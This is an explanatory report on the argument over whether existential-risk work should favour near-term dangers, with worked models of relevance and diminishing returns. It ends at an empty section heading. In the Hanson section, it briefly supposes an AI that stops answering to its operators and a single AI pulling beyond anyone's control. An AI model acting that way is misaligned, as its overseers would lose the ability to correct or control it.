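# Two arguments for focusing existential risk work on near-term risks: short-sightedness and first-mover advantage

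## What the two arguments claim

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an irreversible collapse of civilisation. The usual candidates are pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A researcher with ten working years to spend on reducing existential risk could work on a danger that may arrive in ten years, or on one that she does not expect for eighty. Even if both dangers are equally likely and equally bad, two arguments favour working on the nearer one.

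The short-sightedness argument is that the more distant a danger is, the less anyone now knows about its form, likelihood and remedies. Ten years of work on a distant danger are therefore more likely to be spent on the wrong problem or the wrong solution than ten years on a near one.

The first-mover argument is that only people alive now can work on a near-term risk, while several more generations of researchers can also work on a distant one. Ten years of one researcher's work would therefore be a much larger share of all the work ever done on the near-term risk than of all the work done on the distant one, and additional work usually achieves more when the total is small.

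Economists call that last pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of work on a problem achieves less than the one before. The first people to study a new danger find the obvious safeguards, while the thousandth is more likely to refine someone else's. The first-mover argument depends entirely on this pattern. If the thousandth researcher achieved as much as the first, the value of a researcher's work would not depend on how many people came after her, and the argument would give her no reason to prefer working on the nearer danger.

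In this report, a near-term risk is one that people may have to face within about two decades, and a distant risk is one that comes later. A danger counts as near-term if it could come soon, even if it will more probably come late or never. The cut-off follows Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015). *Allocating risk mitigation across time* compares scenarios in which human-level AI arrives within twenty years with scenarios in which it arrives in the five or so decades after that. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that the cut-off was somewhat arbitrary, and put it where he thought sensible strategies begin to diverge.

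One danger can therefore have a near-term version and a distant version, and these can call for different work. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives climate change as its example. If climate change does enormous damage within the next decade, it will probably be because of a feedback that nobody foresaw, while damage on that scale in a century would probably come from gradual warming caused by industrial emissions. The risk of an asteroid impact, by contrast, is spread roughly evenly over time.

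Direct work is work on a specific risk, such as research on a safeguard. Capacity building is work that increases or improves later effort, such as training, fundraising, investing or recruiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) made much the same distinction, using the terms "object-level" and "meta-level". The distinction matters throughout the debate because a person who cannot usefully do direct work on a distant danger may still be able to build capacity for those who will.

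### When to work on a risk, and which risk to work on

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate the question of when people should work on a given risk with the question of which risk they should work on now. Cotton-Barratt separated the two questions and listed both in his abstract. The distinction matters because the two arguments agree about which risk to work on but disagree about when.

Short-sightedness is a reason to delay work on a danger eighty years away, because researchers seventy years from now will understand it far better than anyone does today. Ord, who called the idea nearsightedness, first used it this way. He wrote that, other things being equal, a unit of labour is worth more the later it comes. First-mover advantage is a reason to start sooner, at least when nobody knows the date of the danger. A danger that most people expect in eighty years might arrive in fifteen,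 and then only the work done in those fifteen years will count. Cotton-Barratt therefore presented his report as an addition to Ord's essay, which had largely favoured building capacity first and doing direct work later. He argued that uncertainty about the date is a reason to do more of the direct work soon.

Both arguments support working on near-term risks now. The short-sightedness argument is that we can see these risks more clearly than distant ones, and the first-mover argument is that fewer people will ever have the chance to work on them.

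Ignorance about the distant danger, which was a reason for delay, has now become a reason for choosing the nearer one. This assumes, without saying so, that the researcher has to spend her ten years on direct work. She knows too little about the distant danger for direct work on it now to be a good use of those years. But if she could earn money, invest it and pay for somebody else's work in the seventieth year, when the nature of the danger is clear, her ignorance would be an equally good reason to save. Nobody can store labour, but capacity building comes fairly close. Taken alone, then, the short-sightedness argument ranks direct work on near dangers above direct work on distant ones, but doesn't settle whether she should do direct work at all.

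Nearness is also only one factor in choosing which risk to work on. Ord's later book *The Precipice* ranks existential risks using a framework that is standard among effective altruists, based on importance, tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little work others are doing). It adds soonness as a further heuristic. *A critique of The Precipice*, which four readers of the book wrote for a criticism contest, finds no major flaw in any of these heuristics but objects that the book gives no rule for combining them. In its example, one person puts AI first because it has the highest probability and may give no warning, while another puts nuclear war first because it could come sooner and would leave humanity weaker against every other threat. The two arguments give a reason why soonness should matter, but soonness alone cannot settle this dispute, and they do not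 claim that it can.

In that framework, the short-sightedness argument concerns tractability, because it is hard to make progress on a problem one cannot see clearly. The first-mover argument concerns neglectedness, which is usually measured by how many people work on a problem today. Cotton-Barratt instead counts all the work the problem will receive before the solution is needed. If a hundred people now work on each of the researcher's two dangers, and neither group ever grows, the dangers are equally neglected by the usual measure. But the near one will have received 1,000 years of work when it arrives and the distant one 8,000, so her ten years add one per cent to the first total and an eighth of one per cent to the second. If the field grows, as Cotton-Barratt expected for AI safety, the gap widens.

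Both arguments are about where the next unit of work should go, so someone can accept them without abandoning distant dangers. As more people move to the near danger, returns there diminish too, and at some point the next researcher does more good elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt thought the likely result was a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late scenarios, and the EA Forum page also recommends a mixture.

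### What the arguments do not assume

In the first-mover argument for near-term risks, present people are first only in time. They are not competing with later people, who would be glad to find the early dangers dealt with. Cotton-Barratt described us as being in "a privileged position" with respect to risks that come early. In business, and in much writing about AI, the first mover is instead the competitor who gets ahead of its rivals. The term has that sense in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), a summary of an interview with Ord, where the first mover is the first laboratory whose AI systems begin to speed up AI research. That laboratory could find itself many effective years ahead of the others.

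Neither argument requires caring less about people who will live later, and thinking otherwise is a more serious misunderstanding than the first. Some people who put near dangers first do care less about later generations. A standard way to express this is a pure rate of time preference, which counts a harm for less merely because it happens later. At one per cent a year, a catastrophe in eighty years would count for about half as much as the same catastrophe in ten. Ord rejects such a rate. According to a reviewer of *The Precipice* in the Australian Book Review, he would discount the interests of future people only to the extent that we are unsure they will exist. Cotton-Barratt's calculations multiply the chance of facing a danger by the chance that extra work averts it, and have no term for which generation would suffer.

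He does allow one discount, for probability. Humanity may not be around to face the later danger, or some unforeseen event may ruin the preparations for it, and either possibility lowers the expected value of work whose benefits come late. A person who gives every generation equal weight should accept this discount, which is likely to be much smaller than the other kind. If the chance of such an event were one in a thousand each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), preparations that become useful in eighty years would lose about seven per cent of their value relative to preparations that become useful in ten.

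Equal weight still slightly favors addressing the early danger, because extinction in ten years would eliminate seventy more years of humanity's future than extinction in eighty years would. But seventy years are too few to affect the choice much for anyone who thinks humanity could last many thousands of years.

Concern for people now alive is another motive for focusing on near-term risks, separate from the two arguments. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, starts from the observation that many people don't want to help the far future and care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. The essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* argues that if a danger may soon kill the listener and everyone she knows, a lecture on the moral standing of future people is an inefficient way to get her attention. That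 may well be right, and appealing to concern for people now alive may be the best way to win support for work on near-term risks.

Both arguments are distinct from the motive of self-preservation, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, an asteroid on a known orbit will arrive in eighty years, engineers already understand how to deflect it, and nobody after the present decade will be able to help. The short-sightedness argument does not apply because we can foresee the danger clearly, and the first-mover argument does not apply because there will be no later workers. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would still prefer to work on a danger ten years away, since most of those people will be dead before the asteroid arrives. Someone who gives all generations equal weight would have no such preference. In the second case, a hundred thousand capable people already work on the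 near danger, while the distant one has none and can expect few. The motive of self-preservation is as strong as before, but the first-mover argument is much weaker.

### How the debate developed

In an essay dated 3 July 2014 and posted on the EA Forum the next day, Ord mainly advised putting more effort into capacity building over the following decade and leaving more of the direct research on specific risks to later decades. On 5 July, a commenter on the post objected with a short version of the first-mover argument. The commenter asked readers to suppose that AI might arrive in ten years or in fifty, and that a good deal of safety research would be done after the first twenty years. One person's contribution would then be relatively larger if AI came in ten years, which the commenter gave as a reason to start research soon.

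Cotton-Barratt developed it the following year in a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and thanked Ord for conversations and comments. The report seems to be the first to pair the two arguments. Ord had used the nearsightedness argument as a reason to postpone research, but Cotton-Barratt used it as a reason to favour early scenarios and presented it alongside the argument from diminishing returns. He tentatively concluded that the field may have been investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he thought them less likely than later ones.

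The EA Forum page extends both arguments from AI to existential risks in general. Its edit history shows that Aaron Gertler wrote the original text, citing only Cotton-Barratt's report, and that a later editor added Ord's essay as a reference. The page is much terser than its sources, and its version of the second argument leaves out diminishing returns, which makes it look as though others being able to act later were enough. The page also gives two considerations on the other side. Risks that emerge later may be larger (Ord had thought it quite plausible that the 22nd century holds more existential risk than the 21st), and building capacity now may increase the total effort that goes into reducing them.

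In January 2026 the Forum's curator, Toby Tremlett, reintroduced Ord's essay to readers and polled them on whether, over the past decade, they should have put more into growing their community and less into research. Ord himself has moved some way towards the near-term side. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he wrote that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. Wiblin also reports that Ord agrees that work aimed at the early arrival of AI is both more concrete and more neglected. Ord therefore grants both arguments, but he still thinks that people who work on the dangers of AI underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results.

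Proponents of the short-sightedness argument hold that direct work should go to risks people understand well enough to act on effectively, which are mostly near-term ones. Proponents of the first-mover argument hold that early risks deserve more work than their probability alone would justify, because nobody can make up for missing work afterwards. Advocates of capacity building, including Ord in 2014, hold that present effort does the most good by enlarging and improving later effort. Others hold that some distant risks need work now, in some cases because the safeguards take decades to build. *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* gives a different reason, arguing that the risk over all future centuries matters more than the risk in this one and calls for institutions that will keep attending to it.

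## Why short-sightedness favours near-term risks

Ord begins with a researcher who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. Her work could turn out to be less useful than she expected for several reasons. She might discover that AI was not the most important risk, or that it was but self-improvement was not the part that mattered. She might also discover that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on policy to regulate AI research instead. Ord later adds that people with better tools might have done the same work much more easily, just as a machine can now sequence in hours a gene that might have taken a biologist years in the 1980s.

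In each case, her work loses some of its value. Ord thinks she relied on luck unnecessarily, because she could have done the work later and chosen it with better information. He doesn't blame her for failing to predict the future.

Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later. He gives no calculation for this guess, and ends the essay by suggesting that someone build quantitative models. He was considering risk from AI, most of which he placed some 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He does not say what the fraction would be for a risk ten or eighty years away.

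### The relevance factor

Cotton-Barratt turned Ord's idea into a term in a formula. The term, n(X), is the relevance of an extra unit of work done now on problem X, compared with work done when the problem has nearly arrived. If a year of work now is worth a fifth of a year of work just before the problem arrives, n(X) is 0.2. Ord's guess corresponds to an n(X) below 0.1.

One can estimate such a factor by giving each of Ord's sources of waste a probability and multiplying together the chances of escaping them. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and apply to a researcher choosing between a danger eighty years away and one ten years away. Each is the probability that her work is wasted in that way, given that it has escaped the kinds of waste listed above it.

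| How the work could go to waste | Danger 80 years away | Danger 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| It addresses the wrong risk | 30% | 10% |
| It addresses the wrong part of the right risk | 40% | 20% |
| It pursues the wrong kind of remedy | 40% | 20% |
| Others would have done it anyway | 50% | 20% |
| Later tools make it cheap | 30% | 10% |
| **Relevance factor** | **0.09** | **0.41** |

The product for the distant danger is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.09, and for the near one it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.41. A year of work on the near danger is therefore worth nearly five times as much. None of the probabilities for the distant danger is below one half, yet their product is below Ord's guess of one tenth. Several moderate doubts are enough to produce a factor that low, even if no one is hopelessly ignorant about any one thing.

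The result is sensitive to the table's assumption that every mishap is a total loss. Ord says only that the researcher wastes some of the value of her work, and research on the wrong remedy may still teach the field something. If each mishap wastes half the value, the factors rise to 0.35 and 0.66, and the near-term risk's advantage falls to less than two to one.

If the relevance factor includes the row for work that others would have done anyway, it counts that waste twice. Such waste is a large part of why returns diminish, and the first-mover argument already includes it. Cotton-Barratt's formula covers it with a separate term for all the work that a problem will ever receive. Without the row, the factors are 0.18 and 0.52, a ratio of about 2.9.

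Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of this ratio for AI from five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, comparing work on AI that comes within twenty years with work on AI that comes later. Without discussing it first, they gave figures of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. These figures and Ord's figure of a tenth could both be right, because Ord compares work on one risk at two dates, while the researchers compared work on two risks at the same date. If the factor for late AI is 0.1 and the ratio is 1.5, the factor for early AI is 0.15, so most work on early AI is wasted as well.

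One of the five thought current work on early AI was less relevant than current work on late AI. Cotton-Barratt doesn't explain the low figure, but he says that people preparing for early AI may have to assume a particular kind of AI to solve at least some cases in time. That assumption can easily turn out wrong.

Five guesses from one institute are weak evidence. Taken at face value, they make short-sightedness a mild reason to prioritise the near-term risk, but too weak to settle the matter alone. Cotton-Barratt's median collected estimate of the scenarios' relative likelihood was 0.22, meaning that early AI was about a fifth as likely as late AI. Multiplying 0.22 by the median relevance ratio of 1.5 gives 0.33, so if nothing else differed, work on late AI would still be worth three times as much as work on early AI.

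### From delaying work to choosing a near risk

A relevance factor below one is first of all a reason to wait. It favours work on near-term risks only when the effort cannot be saved for later. The EA Forum page skips this step, moving in one sentence from our short-sightedness about future risks to the claim that our efforts are better targeted at near-term ones.

Suppose that the two dangers are equally likely and equally bad, and that a researcher has ten years of work to give. By the figures in the table, her ten years are worth about 4.1 years of well-aimed work if she spends them now on the near danger, and 0.9 if she spends them now on the distant one. If she could instead pass her ten years on, undiminished, to somebody working just before either danger arrives, they would be worth the full ten. So if effort could be stored perfectly, short-sightedness would be a reason to delay work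 on both dangers, but not a reason to prefer the near one.

In practice she would lose some of the effort she tried to save. On these figures, she should save it for the distant danger if more than 41 per cent would survive until then, and otherwise work on the near danger now. Much of what she has to offer would not survive. She cannot save her working years for the 2090s, her technical skills will become outdated, and she cannot keep a grant that she must spend by a fixed date. For effort that she cannot save, the choice is between 4.1 and 0.9, so she should work on the near danger. Money survives much better, and so does time that she can convert into money, influence or new recruits. Ord thought these especially resistant to short-sightedness because people can later direct them to whatever turns out to matter.

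Cotton-Barratt weighed the advantage that short-sightedness gives to work on early AI against an option open mainly to people preparing for late AI. They can give up direct work today to generate more of it later.

Advice to delay also goes out of date. The year 2040 was 26 years away when Ord wrote and is 14 years away now. A danger forecast for 2040 has therefore gone from distant to near, and the premise that was once a reason against direct work on it is now a reason for it.

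### Waiting until a danger takes shape

If people can save resources and will understand a distant danger better later, it is fair to ask why anyone should work on it early. Robin Hanson (2022), an economist at George Mason University, asked this in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had stated the general rule three years earlier in an interview, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people should wait for most things to "show themselves in a substantial form" before trying to deal with the problems. There can be exceptions, but anyone who wants early work has to show that their case is one of them.

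Hanson imagines people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. They could not have described a warhead or a phone, let alone chosen good remedies. He thinks it would have been silly to found a field of nuclear studies then, and that a field is worth building only shortly before people need it.

Hanson applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that controlling systems has usually depended on knowing in detail how they do concrete tasks. If a taxi firm hires an AI to schedule its cars and the AI stops sending them to waiting passengers, the firm will soon notice and replace it. Companies and governments also have long experience of managers and generals who stop answering to the people they work for, and he sees no reason to fear an AI in that role much more than a human. Meanwhile, money invested now will pay for much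 more analysis later.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, reaches the opposite conclusion about the same funding choice. It argues that funders should probably be spending more now on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability), and cites the risk that such AI arrives within ten years.

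Waiting is safe only if a danger gives enough warning to build a remedy. Hanson largely accepts this. In the AI Impacts interview he discusses a scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky had put to him, in which a single AI system pulls ahead so suddenly that nobody can influence it afterwards. He grants that if AI arrives this way, people can act only beforehand, and they have to start now because they don't know the date. Suppose the average wait for such an event is two centuries and it is equally likely in every year. The chance that it happens next year is then half a per cent, which Hanson considers high enough to act on. Over the next twenty years the chance is nearly ten per cent.

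Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky about how likely this scenario is. He says most innovation consists of many small improvements with an occasional larger one. As examples, he notes that the performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly over time, and that the few most famous academic papers receive only a small share of all citations. He expected AI to follow the same pattern, and in 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away. He does not object to small groups studying the sudden scenario on budgets proportional to its probability, but he is puzzled that many people reject that scenario and still treat AI risk as urgent.

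Hanson's rule depends on how visible a danger is, and only indirectly on its date. It counts against early work on an unseen danger ten years away as much as on one eighty years away. It stops applying once people can study the problem in working systems, even if the danger is still far off. The rule therefore permits work on existing nuclear arsenals but counts against work on an unforeseen climate feedback that might do enormous damage within a decade. Nearness is only a rough guide to how well we understand a danger, and when we understand a distant danger better than a nearer one, the short-sightedness argument supports work on the distant one.

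### Early research that improves later work

The most direct objection is that waiting does not by itself improve anyone's understanding. If everyone postpones the research, people seventy years from now may know little more about the danger than we do. Ord anticipates this objection and allows that some specialist research may have to come early, to find out whether a risk is credible and which parts of it deserve attention.

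Such research can be worth doing even when the relevance factor is very low. Suppose that a hundred researchers plan to spend the next decade on the distant danger in the table, a total of 1,000 years of work, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that it is the wrong risk. If they could find out whether it is with the first 50 years of work, they would on average free 285 of the remaining 950 years for something better. Such research is more valuable when researchers know less, provided that work done now can reduce their ignorance.

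Whether early research can tell us much about a danger depends on the danger. An astronomer who tracks an asteroid can often learn decades ahead whether it will hit the Earth, but no amount of study in the year 1000 could have shown whether nuclear war was a credible threat. Hanson puts AI closer to the second case, because he thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs rather than abstract descriptions of a system. On that view, early research on AI would have brought few of the benefits Ord hoped for, at least until there were designs to examine.

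Ord also thinks early research could build support. Good early work might give the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, who would contribute far more work than the pioneers could. It would also help with fundraising and recruitment, since he thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep a movement going for long on abstractions alone. But Hanson fears that if many people publicly warn about AI before the problem is acute, the public may learn to treat such warnings as scaremongering and ignore them when they matter. Cotton-Barratt has a similar worry about work on near-term scenarios. If a large effort appears to be based on confidence that AI is coming soon, and AI then fails to arrive, the effort could look silly and make it harder to win attention for the later scenario.

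These effects are compatible, because the harm Hanson and Cotton-Barratt describe comes from public alarm and missed dates. Researchers can publish careful work on a danger without predicting that it will arrive by a certain year.

Ord replies that these exceptions leave his general picture intact, because early research of this kind is valuable for how it helps later work, not as a direct contribution to safety. That seems right, but it changes the practical advice. Someone who accepts both his argument and his caveats should do a small amount of research on a distant danger now, rather than wait until it is close, and should choose projects for what later researchers will learn from them.

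### How quickly our influence fades

Ord worries that we will misdirect our efforts against a distant danger. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers a related worry: even if we succeed, we cannot predict how long the benefit will last. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the far future, which Tarsney takes to begin a thousand years from now. He quotes an early version of the worry from G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast beyond a few centuries.

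Tarsney attributes the difficulty of predictably influencing the far future to our lack of knowledge rather than a lack of power. If a person with ordinary abilities knew the exact chances of every outcome of every action open to her, she could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. The rest of us have the same abilities, but we don't know what to put in the book. Tarsney therefore asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to influence it predictably shrinks.

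Tarsney compares two uses of a million dollars. Spent on public health in poor countries, it buys about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spent on reducing existential risk, for example through research on pandemics, it slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. He puts this increase at only two in a hundred trillion. To get this figure, he assumes that all of humanity's labour over those thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, then calculates what share of that labour a million dollars would buy.

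The benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research helped to save, or, had humanity died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the benefit is still in place after t years is e^(−rt). In the simpler of Tarsney's two models humanity stays on Earth, and each year of its existence is worth v. If p is the increase in the chance of survival, the expected value of the research is approximately

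p × v ÷ r.

Tarsney takes v to be six billion years of healthy life. The research then gains about 0.00012 healthy years for each year that its effect lasts, so the effect has to last about 83 million years on average to match the 10,000 healthy years from public health. This requires r to be below about 0.000000012 a year, which Tarsney calls extremely demanding. In his other model, humanity settles other stars, so the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. The research then beats public health if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or fewer than one cancelling event every 7,400 years or so.

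Tarsney chose most of his inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism. With a less pessimistic estimate of what a million dollars can do, and a future on Earth worth a hundred times as much each year, the research is worth more than the public health programme in the simpler model as long as r is below 0.006. Allowing for uncertainty also favours the research. If we give only a one-in-a-thousand chance to the settlement of space, and a further one in a thousand to cancelling events being as rare as one in a million years, the research is worth about 47 times as much as the public health programme. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because nearly all of the value comes from very unlikely but enormously valuable outcomes, and many people doubt that we should base decisions on such outcomes.

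His challenge doesn't favour near-term existential risks over distant ones, at least when both fall within the next thousand years. Preventing an extinction ten years from now and preventing one eighty years from now both help humanity reach the far future, and whatever might cancel the benefit after that is equally likely to do so in either case. If the challenge succeeds, it is a reason to move money from existential risk work to public health.

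His question about the speed of fading does apply to Ord's argument, however. If work on a risk thirty years away loses nine tenths of its value, and the rate of loss is constant, each year of distance removes a little over seven per cent of the remaining value. At eighty years only about 0.2 per cent would be left, far less than the nine per cent in the table. But the rate is probably not constant. Much of what keeps us from understanding a danger thirty years away is ignorance of things like what technology people will have or who will be in power, and that ignorance is already so nearly complete at thirty years that it cannot get much worse.

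If relevance falls steeply at first and then levels off, a researcher gains a lot by switching from a danger fifty years away to one ten years away, but very little by switching from one eighty years away to one fifty years away. Nobody has measured this decline over such long periods. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead, and he notes that even forecasts of ten years or more are often too vague to score.

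## Why only people alive now can act on early risks

The median estimates of likelihood and relevance that Cotton-Barratt collected favoured work on late AI by three to one. But also accounting for how much work other people will do on each problem reverses the order.

Cotton-Barratt writes that many people will be able to work on late risks, but "only we are in a position to mitigate early risks". If AI arrives in sixty years instead of twenty, researchers will have had forty more years to prepare, probably in a richer world that pays more attention to the danger. Because additional work achieves less as more people contribute, a researcher may achieve so much more by preparing for early AI than for late AI that it is worth her time, even though early AI is unlikely.

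The argument assumes that later people will do a good deal of work on late risks. It also depends on how quickly returns diminish, a question Cotton-Barratt had worked on before he wrote the report.

### How quickly returns diminish

He belonged to the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between causes. Its *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* starts by distinguishing hard problems by how well people can estimate the work they require. Giving every child a laptop would be hard, but people can estimate the cost fairly well. Nobody can say even roughly how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a precise description of human values.

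The model gives each problem of this second sort a fixed difficulty, D. Doing D units of work solves the problem, and doing any less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows D, each extra unit of work has some chance of being the one that solves the problem.

Someone with no idea of the size of D might think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 10,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If x is the smallest plausible difficulty and y the largest, the chance that a total of r units of work will be enough is

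ln(r/x) ÷ ln(y/x),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of r adds the same amount to the chance of success. The first doubling may take ten people and the tenth takes thousands, so a single extra unit adds less and less. The amount it adds is 1/(r × w), where w stands for ln(y/x), the width of the range of plausible difficulties. The value of an extra unit is therefore proportional to 1/r.

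Suppose that each of the researcher's two dangers could need anything from 10 to 100,000 years of work to solve, and that the near one will again have received 1,000 years and the distant one 8,000. This formula then gives a 50 per cent chance of having a solution for the near danger and about 73 per cent for the distant one. Her ten years would add roughly 0.11 percentage points to the first figure and 0.014 to the second, so they would raise the chance of a solution eight times as much if she spent them on the near danger.

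In this calculation, r includes work that nobody has started yet. Her contribution makes a difference only if everyone else's work would fall just short of D by the deadline and hers closes the gap. Work that others do after she retires can make hers unnecessary just as easily as work they did before she began.

A log-uniform distribution is a crude model of ignorance, and the Global Priorities Project offers it as an approximation that should hold over the middle of the range. The Pareto distribution, another common model of ignorance, also makes the value of an extra unit proportional to 1/r. If a problem may have no solution, one multiplies the result by the probability that a solution exists, which lowers the value of the work but doesn't change the 1/r pattern.

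Some evidence suggests that whole fields of research follow the same pattern. In a companion piece, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas that contain many different problems, though he presents it only as a good first approximation. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while spending on science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt says that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain it.

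Cotton-Barratt also reports a less convenient finding by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew logarithmically with the total only in mature fields. In young fields it grew with the square root of the total, so returns diminished more slowly. Cotton-Barratt doubts that a count of contributors measures progress well. Still, existential risk research was a young field in 2015, and the difference between the two growth patterns matters a great deal.

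### The direct value of work on early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares the direct effect of a little extra work on each problem. It assumes that this work has no influence on how much anyone else does. S is the problem of making AI safe if it comes soon, and L is the same problem if it comes later. The value v of extra work on either is the probability p of having to face the problem, multiplied by the probability m that the extra work solves it:

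v(S) = p(S) × m(S), and v(L) = p(L) × m(L).

With logarithmic returns, m is proportional to 1/r. It is also proportional to the relevance factor n, because work aimed at the wrong target counts for less. Replacing m by n/r and dividing one value by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)].

The last fraction is inverted because an extra unit of work is less valuable when other people do more in total. Short-sightedness is the middle term, and either of the other two can outweigh it. A threefold advantage in relevance counts exactly as much as a threefold advantage in neglect.

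Short-sightedness also has a small effect on the last term. Cotton-Barratt measures r in units adjusted for relevance, so a badly aimed year of work adds less than a year to the total. In the earlier example, the relevance factors were 0.18 for the distant danger and 0.52 for the near one, leaving out work that others would have done anyway. If relevance rises steadily to 1 as each danger approaches, the 8,000 years of work on the distant danger count as 4,720 and the 1,000 years on the near one as 760. The ratio of the totals falls from 8 to about 6.2. Multiplying this by the relevance ratio of 2.9 makes the researcher's time about eighteen times as valuable on the near danger when both are equally likely. She should still prefer the near danger if it were a tenth as likely as the distant one.

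The fuller model in the report's appendix also has a term for how hard each problem is. Cotton-Barratt left it out of the simple version because it rarely changes the answer much. The term depends on how many orders of magnitude the plausible difficulties cover. Even if they covered six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the term would change the ratio by only a factor of two.

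Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave eight estimates of relative likelihood after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other terms without any discussion. The table also includes h, the amount of work people had already done on each problem, which is part of his second model.

| Quantity | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of early AI relative to late, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
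| Relevance of present work on early AI relative to late, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work on late AI relative to early, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work on late AI relative to early, h(L)/h(S) | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra year of work on early AI was worth a little over three times as much as a year on late AI. With the other two medians unchanged, early AI would have had to be fifteen times less likely than late AI for this advantage to disappear.

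Cotton-Barratt adds a technical warning that deserves more attention than he gives it. Nobody knows what r will be, so the formula should use the expected value of 1/r, which is not the same as 1 divided by the expected value of r. For example, suppose that early AI will certainly receive 1,000 years of work, while late AI is equally likely to receive 2,000 or 18,000. The average for late AI is 10,000, ten times the figure for early AI. But the average of 1/2,000 and 1/18,000 is 1/3,600, so the formula should use a ratio of only 3.6, and the overall result falls from 3.3 to about 1.2.

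Later people might neglect late risks, in which case work done on those risks now would be very valuable. A researcher who is confident that later people will work hard on late risks can ignore this possibility. A researcher who thinks they may well neglect them has less reason to leave those risks to later people, even if she expects them to do a great deal on average.

### When present work attracts later work

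Cotton-Barratt's least favourite assumption is that work done now leaves everyone else's efforts unchanged. A good paper may bring new people into a field, and they may train others. His second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that each field grows exponentially from the work already done in it. If somebody raises the total work done so far on a problem by one per cent, then for as long as the field grows, the total stays one per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

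Suppose a field has accumulated 100 years of work and a newcomer adds one more. If the field grows tenfold before the deadline, the total will be 1,010 years instead of 1,000. If it grows a thousandfold, the total will be 101,000 instead of 100,000. With logarithmic returns, a one per cent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success in either case, so it makes no difference how long the field has to grow. Work on early AI therefore loses the advantage that a shorter period of preparation gave it in the first model.

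What still matters is how much work each field has already received, since one more year is a larger proportion of a small field. The ratio becomes

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)].

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on late AI was now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on early AI.

The simple formula has no relevance term, presumably because most of the benefit comes from the people the work attracts, who can choose their projects later with better information. Including the median relevance ratio of 1.5 would make the result 0.99, which is nearly a tie.

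Cotton-Barratt thinks his assumptions about growth are unrealistic and favour late AI. Fields run out of interested people, and once a field has stopped growing, an early recruit has only brought forward the arrival of people who would have joined anyway. A field with fifty years ahead of it is more likely to reach that point than one with ten. The model also treats the two fields as separate, and he is unsure which of them this favours.

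Some work on early AI would surely still help if AI arrived late, because the people who did it would keep what they learned and many would turn to the later problem. On the median figures, work on early AI would match work on late AI in the growth model if about a third of its value carried over in this way and none of the value of work on late AI carried over to the early case. That seems fairly easy to achieve for research on how to control AI systems in general, but harder for a safeguard designed around a particular system.

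Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between his models, but averaging 3.3 and 0.66 would not find it. The 3.3 comes from comparing direct work on early AI with direct work on late AI, and the 0.66 from comparing the growth that each kind of work produces. Many people face a choice between direct work on early AI and building a larger field for late AI, which neither number covers. He concluded that work on the late problem is useful mainly for attracting more attention and more work, and that people should design it with that in mind. He left open how its value compares with the direct value of work on early AI. Ord had suggested a year earlier that an hour of movement building might yield a hundred hours of later labour. If so, field growth could matter far more than anything in the first model.

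### How much the answer depends on the inputs

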